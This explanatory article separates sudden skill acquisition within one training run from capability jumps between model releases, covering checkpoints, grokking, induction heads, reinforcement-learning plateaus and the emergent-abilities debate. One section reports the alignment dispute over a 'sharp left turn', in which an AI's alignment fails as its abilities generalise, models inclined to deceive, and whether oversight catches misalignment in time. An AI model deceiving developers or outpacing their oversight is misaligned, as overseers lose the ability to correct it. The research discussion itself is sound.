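# Sudden learning within a training run and capability jumps between AI model releases

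## Training runs, releases and the dispute over sudden capability

People use the word "sudden" for two kinds of capability gain in AI and often confuse them. A sudden acquisition happens when an ability goes from nearly absent to nearly complete within a small fraction of a single training run. A release jump happens when a company releases a model that beats its predecessors by more than the earlier trend predicts for the time between them. Sudden acquisitions take place over training steps and release jumps over months, and either can happen without the other.

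The difference matters most for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend and would reject. Most safeguards against misalignment depend on someone examining the model at the right time, and the way companies build models determines when that is possible.

### The life of a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Training starts with random parameter values. The developer measures the model's error on a batch of text, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Each adjustment is a step, and a continuous series of steps is a training run.

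Pretraining comes first, once the developer has collected and cleaned the data. The model learns to predict an enormous body of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, this takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The number to watch during pretraining is the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. For a text of N tokens:

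loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-four chance has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. If it improves to one in two, the loss falls to about 0.69. Because the loss is an average over all the tokens in the text, learning one new skill may barely change it.

A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. Developers then shape its behaviour through post-training. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, as judged by people or by automatic checks such as whether a program runs correctly. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so building the model and testing it are not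 clearly separate stages.

Developers save checkpoints during a training run. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters at one step, and without one nobody can test what the model could do at step 30,000 once the run has reached step 90,000. Checkpoints are an imperfect record because developers usually plan the size of the parameter updates over the whole run, and a copy from the middle has missed the later updates. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints from partway through a long run did worse than models that had completed a full run on the same amount of text.

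The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside its developer's own organisation before or without public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) collects examples from the companies' own documents. OpenAI staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and Anthropic provisionally used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training.

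Release is the last stage, and the model mostly stops changing after it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a deployed model does not learn from the people who talk to it. The developer may gather feedback, train a new version and replace the old one, but these updates come in separate batches, and users may not know when one has happened.

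### Who can look, and when

During pretraining, the developer's own staff can watch the loss continuously and test checkpoints as often as they are willing to pay for. Almost all outsiders depend on open research projects, some of which publish far more checkpoints than others. Each model in the Pythia family has 154 public checkpoints: one at step 0, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The alternatives listed in *Learning to Read Out* (2026) have much sparser checkpoints. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps, and Olmo 3 has none between step 0 and step 1,000 of its first stage. Some projects also publish checkpoints from post-training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), for example, uses public checkpoints from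 every post-training stage of the Tülu 3.1 models. The leading commercial developers publish no such series for their best models.

During internal deployment, employees and perhaps a few invited testers also gain access to a model. Regulators receive only partial information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been in use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither text specifies what information about internal deployment a developer must disclose. The public generally learns what a system can do when the company deploys it externally or shortly afterwards, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes.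 Employees may therefore have used a model for months before its public release.

Even with access to a model, testers have to elicit its abilities, because nobody can read them directly from the parameters. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to draw out an ability the model already has in latent form. A poor prompt can make a capable model look incapable, so an unchanged checkpoint's score can jump without any learning when someone finds a better prompt or gives the model a calculator.

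### What a claim of suddenness needs

"The model suddenly learned arithmetic" is not yet a claim anyone can check. It lacks a measured quantity, an axis and an observation interval.

The measured quantity might be the loss, the share of sums the model gets right, or the share of conversations in which it deceives a user. These can change quite differently across the same checkpoints.

The axis is whatever runs along the bottom of the graph, and three are in common use:

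- Training step. The points are one model at successive moments of one run.
- Model size, or the computing budget for training. The points are different finished models side by side. A gain that appears between one size and the next is a scale jump, and much of the talk of "emergent abilities" concerns these.
- Calendar date. The points are successive released models, which may differ in size, data, post-training and tools all at once.

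The models plotted along the size axis come from separate training runs. A small model does not grow into the larger one next to it on the graph, so the gap between them does not represent a change over time, although the axis is easy to misread that way.

The observation interval is the gap between successive checkpoint tests or successive public releases. An example with made-up numbers shows its effect.

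Imagine a run of 120,000 steps and a test of arithmetic on which accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, with t as the training step:

accuracy(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 60,000)/2,000))

Accuracy passes 10% about 4,400 steps before the midpoint and 90% about 4,400 steps after it, so the climb takes roughly 8,800 steps. The transition width is this climb's share of the run, or 7%. Two observers could sample the same curve at different intervals, one at Pythia's usual spacing of 1,000 steps and the other at SmolLM3's spacing of 40,000.

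| Training step | Checkpoint every 1,000 steps (selected readings) | Checkpoint every 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 52,000 | 2% | no reading |
| 56,000 | 12% | no reading |
| 60,000 | 50% | no reading |
| 64,000 | 88% | no reading |
| 68,000 | 98% | no reading |
| 80,000 | 100% | 100% |

Both observers have accurate data about the same model. The one with frequent checkpoints sees a gradual rise, with neighbouring readings differing by at most about 12 percentage points. The other has only four readings, 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%, which look like a sudden jump.

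The sparse record still shows that the climb took no more than 40,000 steps. But it cannot distinguish this curve from one that rose in a straight line from step 40,000 to step 80,000, because both would produce the same readings. An observer who tested every ten steps would never see accuracy change by more than about an eighth of a percentage point between tests, and might not think the climb was sudden.

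Researchers partly choose the interval between the checkpoints they study. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses only one in ten of Pythia's checkpoints after step 3,000. Sometimes the first available checkpoint comes too late. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) leaves out Bloom, another open model family, because its public checkpoints probably begin after the change under study had ended.

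How sudden the climb looks also depends on the axis. If the imaginary run proceeds at 2,000 steps a day, the climb takes about four and a half days out of sixty. Someone who sees only finished models, six months apart, measures 0% on one and 100% on the next, and cannot tell whether the ability took four days to develop or forty.

### Why alignment researchers argue about it

Some alignment researchers expect general reasoning to emerge fairly suddenly and outpace the good behaviour instilled by training. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted that some team would eventually get an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master fields like physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment would fail "in the same stroke". This scenario is known as the "sharp left turn". If he is right, safe behaviour in every earlier version is weak evidence that the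 version making this leap will be safe.

Others answer that AI progress has been continuous and will probably remain so. Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) argues that continuity implies intermediate systems, such as ones that are only moderately general, or that are inclined to deceive but bad at it. Developers who kept testing for deception as they trained a model would catch the clumsy attempts first, learn from them, and have more than one try at getting alignment right. Kulveit adds that continuity does not imply safety. *takes on takeoff* warns that after a jump, old alignment techniques may stop working and there may be little time between a warning and a catastrophe. It also notes that any scheme in which one AI supervises a slightly smarter one needs the gap between them to stay small.

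Much of this argument leaves unstated whether "sudden" refers to training steps or calendar time. *Sharp Left Turn*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate takes place, defines the scenario as something that happens "as an AI trains", which refers to training steps. Quintin Pope, a critic, reads it the same way in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, where he argues against an explosion of capability over a tiny "SGD time frame" (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the procedure that trains a model through small adjustments). But people who defend continuity often refer to change over calendar time. In the discussion under *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a response to the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, one participant pictures a long sequence of increasingly capable models, with no clear point at which general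 intelligence arrives. The same participant doubts that an alignment technique could work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips, which is roughly what happens in the book's story.

Those are two separate claims. A smooth sequence of releases is weak evidence about what can happen within sixteen hours of training, and an abrupt change within one run does not refute a smooth trend over several years. Kulveit recognized the problem early and suggested distinguishing continuity in real time from continuity in learning time, after people began citing jumps during language model training as an objection.

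Part of the disagreement does not depend on the shape of a capability curve, so specifying the curve's axes does not settle it. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* reproduces a passage in which the computer scientist Boaz Barak objects that Yudkowsky and Soares implicitly assume a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and everything before it. Their defenders reply that the threshold they care about is the point at which an AI could kill everyone if it tried. They argue that the final test of its alignment therefore comes only once, however smoothly its abilities grew. Gradualists answer that misaligned tendencies would show up well before then, in smaller failures.

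*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* observes that people often confuse discontinuous progress with progress that is merely very fast. A commenter on Kulveit's post asked whether a perfectly continuous rise from a preschooler's level to superintelligence over 24 hours would differ in any practical way from a leap. A reply said it would, because a developer could still stop halfway if oversight was quick enough to notice the rise. Continuity would not help a developer who tested only once a week.

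So a claim that an ability arrived suddenly leaves open which kind of suddenness the speaker means, what measurements would show it, and how it affects the chance of noticing misalignment in time to act.

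## Sudden acquisition within a training run

The point of emergence is the first training step at which a model passes the researcher's chosen test for a skill. The transition width is how long the model takes to acquire the skill, and only this width determines whether the acquisition is sudden. A skill that improves by the same small amount at every step also has a point of emergence, because it still crosses the pass mark at some step.

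The maximum width that counts as sudden is a matter of convention. The pretraining transitions described below take roughly 1% of a run or less, compared with 7% for the transition in the imaginary arithmetic run above.

### Grokking and loss spikes

"Grokking" means generalizing to unseen examples long after fitting the training data, though people often use the word for any abrupt learning. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained neural networks on small datasets generated by simple algorithms. Some networks went from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen examples long after they had overfitted the training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines grokking as reaching near-perfect training accuracy at time t_train and near-perfect test accuracy only at a much later time t_test. This gap between the training and test curves is different from transition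 width, which measures the steepness of a single curve.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay between fitting the training data and generalising to the overall size of a network's parameters. Training loss is L-shaped when plotted against that size, while test loss is U-shaped. A network with large parameters can therefore fit its training data immediately but generalise only after its parameters have slowly shrunk. By controlling parameter size, they induced grokking on tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the algorithmic datasets where it was first observed.

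In grokking, the training error is already near its minimum when the model acquires the ability. When a model suddenly acquires a skill during pretraining, however, the training loss falls at the same time, at least on the tokens that require the new skill.

In a loss spike, the parameter updates become unstable, the loss rises sharply, and the model gets worse at many things at once, though it usually recovers. Someone who tests one checkpoint at the height of the spike and another after the recovery will see a sudden gain, although the model has only regained abilities it had before the spike. For *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) set up million-step training runs of BERT, an early Google language model, but analysed only the first 300,000 steps because not every run stayed numerically stable after that.

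### Fifty runs of the Pythia models

The most direct measurements of sudden acquisition are in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. The runs differ in their seed, the random number that determines the starting parameters. *PolyPythias* (2025), which added extra seeds to the Pythia family, found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

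Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying task, the model sees a string ending in 9, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply the 9. In-context repetition is similar but shorter. The model sees "atten" followed by "tion", then "atten" again, and has to supply "tion". In pattern completion, the model has to give the next entry in a numbered list. In indirect object identification, it has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

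The point of emergence is then

t* = the smallest t for which argmax over y of p_t(y | x) equals y*

where x is the prompt, y* is the correct token and p_t is the model's prediction at step t. In words, it is the first step at which the correct token is the model's top choice. To find it, Baherwani and colleagues did not test all 154 checkpoints of every run. They used binary search: test a checkpoint in the middle, discard the half of the run that cannot contain the answer, and repeat, which takes about eight tests. This works only if a model that has found the right answer never loses it again, and they report that this held in practice. The recorded time is the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

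All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned to copy, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Among the runs that succeeded, those of the same size learned at quite different steps, and larger models learned earlier on average. Indirect object identification was harder, and most seeds often lacked it even at around 124 million parameters.

The evidence of suddenness is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It stayed very small until the last checkpoint before emergence and was far higher at the next one. Late Pythia checkpoints lie 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps, and

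1,000 / 143,000 ≈ 0.00699

so a climb that starts and finishes between two of them takes less than 0.7% of the run. This is only an upper limit. But 0.7% is not a small amount of training in absolute terms, since 1,000 Pythia steps cover about 2 billion tokens of text.

### Moving attention patterns back in time

Baherwani and colleagues then asked what had changed between the two checkpoints. Pythia models are transformers, the standard design for language models, in which components called attention heads carry information between tokens. For each token, a head divides a fixed total weight among that token and the earlier ones, then computes the weighted average of their contents. The table of these weights, S, is the head's attention pattern. If V holds the contents, the head's output is the product SV.

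They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern, S′. They then ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, which could not yet do the task, and replaced the output SV with S′V in one head at a time, leaving the rest of the checkpoint unchanged. They discarded heads whose main change was to put more weight on the first token of the text, a common behavior with no obvious bearing on the task. From the rest, they kept the 16 heads whose transplanted patterns most raised the probability of the correct token.

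With these patterns transplanted together, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. Transplanting more heads improved performance further, so no single head was responsible for the ability. In the copying task, two of the heads had at first spread their attention almost evenly, but later one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied.

This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint already had most of the other machinery and lacked the patterns. The result probably overstates the patterns' importance somewhat, because the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final test, and because a pattern that points to the right token in a copying task nearly supplies the answer.

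The single-prompt design also limits the claim about width, because the ability to do a task emerges at different steps for different prompts, even within one run. For copying in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of important heads for two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, against about 5% for randomly chosen heads, so the prompts rely on some of the same heads but mostly different ones. Accuracy averaged over a thousand copying prompts could therefore climb much more slowly than the probability of the correct answer on any one of them.

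Plotting probability can also hide early progress. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is a large improvement in log-perplexity but looks flat on a graph that runs from 0 to 1. The 0.7% figure therefore applies only to the visible part of the rise, and slow progress may have come before it. All of these models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks are elementary. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated abilities in larger models develop the same way.

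### Why sparse patterns arrive all at once

Ordinary text has no correct attention pattern to compare a model's against, so Baherwani and colleagues built artificial tasks that have one. In the linear-map task, the model reads 16 random bits and must predict 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits: it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is Ax mod 2, where x is the input and A is a fixed 16-by-16 matrix with three ones in each row and zeros elsewhere. The correct attention pattern is sparse because each output bit depends on only three inputs.

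In a parity task, finding only some of the relevant input bits does not reduce the loss. Suppose an output bit is the parity of input bits 2, 7 and 11, and the model has found only 2 and 7. Bit 11 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and changing it flips the answer, so a prediction from the other two is right exactly half the time. The loss on that output stays at ln 2, about 0.69, the same as if the model had found none of the bits. It can fall to zero once the model attends to all three. Until the model is close to doing so, hardly any small change to its parameters reduces the loss.

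The training curves fit this account. The loss of a one-layer transformer with eight heads stayed flat for long periods between sharp drops, and each drop corresponded to learning one row of A. In one case, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads shifted from attending almost uniformly to attending to the correct bits for a single output. Different seeds learned the rows in different orders.

To check whether the search for the pattern was the obstacle, the researchers added a multiple of A to the model's attention scores as a hint. The plateaus disappeared, and the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

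The number of possible patterns is a rough guide to the difficulty. The transformer learned the version with 3 bits chosen out of 16, which has 560 possibilities. With 8 bits out of 16, which has 12,870, it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, although with the hint it needed fewer than 1,000. It also made almost no progress with 3 bits out of 32, which has 4,960. Rules that used only one bit, or all of them, were easy at all of these lengths.

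Longer inputs make even a simple pattern harder to learn. In a second task, each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Lengthening the rows from 4 cells to 256 turned smooth loss curves into abrupt ones, and at 512 cells no model made progress within 10,000 steps. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives a comparable result for a simplified transformer. The time before a particular copying circuit appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would quadruple the time.

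More attention heads helped on both artificial tasks, perhaps because each head searches for patterns independently. That would help explain why the larger Pythia models learned earlier. But not every way of making a model larger helps, since transformers with 8 or 12 layers failed on the linear-map task that a one-layer transformer could solve.

Unlike in parity tasks, partial knowledge helps a model predict most language. Copying is a partial exception because it requires two attention heads to work together, and neither helps much alone.

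### Induction heads

The best-known earlier finding concerned that pair of heads. An induction head completes repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head then attends to the token marked "preceded by A", which is B, and copies it.

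*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, tracked 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning, the improvement in prediction from having more preceding text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. During a window early in training, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) to about 0.4, where it stayed. A loss 0.4 nats lower means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability.

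The improvement occurred between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens, an estimated range of perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. If those percentages mark its start and end, the transition took about 1% of the run. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form them, never showed the improvement.

The timing could still be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to let a single attention head see the previous token directly, without help from a head in an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Knocking out the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning. For the large models, the researchers had no such knockouts and only 15 checkpoints per run, so that evidence is only a coarse correlation.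 In a controlled setting, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found a sudden fall in loss that coincided with the formation of induction circuits, after which accuracy reached 99.99%.

The change made some predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" the second time it appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley". Olsson and colleagues considered such transitions relevant to safety, since unwanted behaviour might emerge just as abruptly.

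Induction heads help with so much text that when they form, the overall loss curve shows a small bump where the loss briefly falls faster. Many other transitions would not be visible in the overall loss. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and found a shift from fragments to whole words that was clear in its vocabulary but not apparent in its loss. One tiny model is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect, because the loss is an average over all tokens.

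### Syntax in BERT

BERT learns by filling in masked words, and Chen and colleagues found a steep drop in its loss between about step 20,000 and step 30,000 in each of three runs. That is 1% of the million steps they had planned, or 3% of the 300,000 they analysed. They dated the changes inside the drop by looking for the sharpest bend in a curve f:

break = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

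This formula compares the gain over the next Δ steps with the gain over the previous Δ steps. Almost any curve has a sharpest bend, just as it has a point of emergence, so the formula only identifies the step where the bend occurs, and readers have to judge from the curve itself whether the change was sudden.

At the earlier of the two bends, attention heads began to specialise in grammatical relations. One head might connect "ugly" with the noun it describes, for example. Shortly afterwards, the model got better at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. Both changes were still abrupt when Chen and colleagues used continuous measures instead of accuracy, so the jump was not caused by pass-or-fail scoring.

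They also tested whether the grammatical heads mattered by penalising them during training. When the penalty was applied throughout, neither bend clearly appeared, and accuracy on the sentence pairs after 100,000 steps was 67% instead of 74%. So the model lost the more complex grammar but kept some of the rest. But across seeds, models with more of this attention structure were not better at grammar, which suggests that the structure is necessary for some skills but is not a good measure of them.

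When the researchers removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, the model was slightly better, at least for a while, than one trained without it. Removing it around step 6,000, in the middle of a different transition that the penalty had brought on, produced the worst model of all. A training run appears to be unusually sensitive to intervention during a sudden change.

### Jumps in reinforcement learning

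Reinforcement learning has its own cause of long plateaus, since a model can learn from success only if it sometimes succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with programming puzzles in an invented language, based on an old Flash game about sorting robots. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family even with 128 attempts at each.

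At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, and the algorithm reinforced the attempts that scored better than others at the same puzzle. If all 16 fail, there is nothing to reinforce. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q. The expected number of puzzles per step with at least one success is

48 × [1 − (1 − q)^16]

With q at 0.01%, that is one useful puzzle every 13 steps. At 1% it is about 7 puzzles per step, and at 10% it is 39. Each improvement supplies more material for the next, so progress is very slow and then very fast. (The calculation treats all puzzles as equally hard, which they were not.)

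The model made no progress when it was rewarded only for complete solutions from the start. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then it found the key strategy, and its success rate rose to nearly 100%. In a separate experiment on programs that simulate bouncing balls, success on the training problems stayed near zero until about step 200 of 300 and then jumped to 70%.

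Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but it does not fit the definition above because the jump occurred in reward on the training problems themselves. It is still a sudden acquisition of an ability that was close to absent beforehand. The 12,800 earlier attempts at the puzzles produced no successes, whereas a true success rate of 0.1% per attempt would have produced about a dozen.

The jump did not happen on a harder family of puzzles, where the partial-credit stage never led to a complete solution. The bouncing-ball model succeeded 60–70% of the time on some new combinations of skills it had learned separately, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of idea. Reusing successful attempts made the jump happen earlier, so its timing depends partly on the training method.

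*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) explains such plateaus mathematically. When the next level of problem is much harder than the last, almost all the early rewards come from lucky guesses, where the model reaches the right answer through faulty steps, so they push the model in random directions. The success rate rises sharply only once correct chains of reasoning become common enough to influence training. On this theory, the abruptness comes from large steps in difficulty, not from reinforcement learning itself.

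### Aha moments

The most famous claim of sudden learning in reinforcement learning is the "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this model by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek reported that accuracy and response length rose during training, and that the model began to reconsider what it had already written. Phrases such as "wait" often signal this.

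The behaviour was present before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote "aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, but reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a similar result from an attempt to replicate R1-Zero, in which self-reflection was present at epoch 0, before training began. Reflection can also increase gradually rather than abruptly, as it did in the run described in *SRPO* (2025), where it was rare at first.

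Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. They examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs starting from pretrained models that almost never wrote it. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 trained models still almost never wrote "wait". The other, a 4-billion-parameter model, began to write it at a modest rate. Open-Reasoner-Zero, one of the 17, went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy while writing "wait" 4 times in 2.4 million tokens. Some of its gain may be elicitation, since the starting model did poorly with the prompt format used.

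In most cases the word came from the training data. Olmo 3, an open model, wrote it 0.04 times per thousand tokens at the end of its main pretraining stage and 4.03 times at the end of the next stage, whose data included written-out reasoning. Accuracy on the same problems rose from 0.1% to 35.7%. Both were measured only at the end of each stage, so it is unclear whether either change was sudden.

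Reinforcement learning then amplified the model's existing use of "wait". Over one Olmo 3 run, the rate rose from 4.9 per thousand tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900, then fell to 12.4 by the end. The punctuation changed more abruptly than the rate. The model had almost always put a comma after "wait", but largely stopped between steps 1,000 and 1,900.

Counting a word is an imperfect measure of reflection, since a model can reconsider an answer without announcing it. Asking another language model to judge whether a sentence is a genuine revision can also be unreliable. Kou and colleagues had human experts and two AI judges label the same 60 sentences from the start and end of the Olmo 3 run. The experts' labels showed the share of genuine revisions rising from 1.3% to 15.9%. One AI judge's labels also showed a rise, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%.

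## Jumps across model size

The changes described so far happened within one model as it trained. A scale jump is a difference in ability between finished models of different sizes, so it does not show how quickly the larger model learned the ability.

### The original claims

By the early 2020s, developers knew that loss falls smoothly and predictably as they add parameters, data and computing power, a pattern they call a scaling law. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that particular abilities can appear abruptly even while average performance improves smoothly, much as one day's weather is harder to predict than the seasonal average. Their clearest example was three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter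 model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%.

Ganguli and colleagues gave a similar example from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. These abilities are harmless, but the researchers worried that a harmful one could appear the same way, with no sign of it in smaller models.

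Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Their examples came from models with 40 million to 540 billion parameters. One was a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change in architecture.

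The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. Three-digit arithmetic appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Better training data may explain this, though nobody had run the experiments to isolate the cause. So even in the original work, the size thresholds applied only to the models people had trained.

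### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offered a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p, that the answer is k tokens long, and that the model scores a point only if the whole answer is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, which is roughly but not exactly true, then

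score = p^k

The table shows five imaginary models of increasing size answering questions whose answers are ten tokens long.

| Model | Tokens right (p) | Average wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right (p^10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 4.5 | 0.3% |
| B | 65% | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| C | 75% | 2.5 | 5.6% |
| D | 85% | 1.5 | 20% |
| E | 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

Both columns describe the same outputs, but the number of wrong tokens falls by one at every step, while the number of perfect answers barely changes over the first two steps and then rises sharply. A small test makes the contrast starker, because with only 50 questions, model A would score zero about 88% of the time and model B about half the time, so both could easily appear to have no ability.

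The GPT-3 figures fit this account reasonably well. If the sum has four digits and each digit is one token, getting 8% of sums right corresponds to getting about 53% of digits right, and 80% of sums corresponds to about 95% of digits. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate their argument by assuming that the loss on each token follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α), with α negative

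A curve of this form drawn through the results for the two larger GPT-3 models predicts that a model with 6 billion parameters would get about 0.6% of sums right, which agrees with the reported figure of under 1%. This is a weak test, because such a curve can always pass through two points and the third figure is only an upper limit. But it shows that the sharp upturn in the graph is compatible with smooth underlying improvement.

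There is also a wide gap between the 175-billion-parameter model and the one before it, which is about 13 times smaller. The share of wrong digits falls from 47% to 5% between them, a large gain even under the gentler measure. The observation interval here is the ratio between neighbouring model sizes, and a large ratio has the same effect as sparse checkpoints.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers. When they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict marking but generated many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. For LaMDA, they replaced right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps they had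 examined disappeared. They also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable metric, though they knew of no earlier reports of jumps in such networks.

They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. That figure is harder to interpret than the rescoring experiments, because if BIG-Bench uses those two metrics much more often than others, many of the jumps would appear under them even if the choice of metric made no difference.

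Many published jumps shrink or vanish under another metric. Schaeffer went further than this evidence supports in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved at model sizes where accuracy was still near chance. But they also pointed out that jumps occur on classification tasks, where small errors can't accumulate over a long answer.

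Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and evaluated checkpoints during training. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at 25% until a model's pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The probability that the model gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, followed the same pattern. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues doubt that this always reflects real progress on the task. After the threshold, performance climbed gradually as the loss fell further, which looks like a delayed start rather than a leap. All-or-nothing scoring would not produce this pattern.

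Sometimes the strict score is also the one that matters. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one broken line may not run. If a task requires a model to get every step right, the model's usefulness or danger really can rise as steeply as p^k. Tracking the share of correct tokens still gives earlier notice, because in the table that share improves steadily across models A, B and C while the number of complete successes is still close to zero.

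### Two hundred runs at every size

A scaling graph usually has one run at each size, so an unusual run can be mistaken for an effect of size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers, with 200 random seeds at each size. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, so they had to learn a method that also worked on longer numbers. The researchers changed model size by varying either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer.

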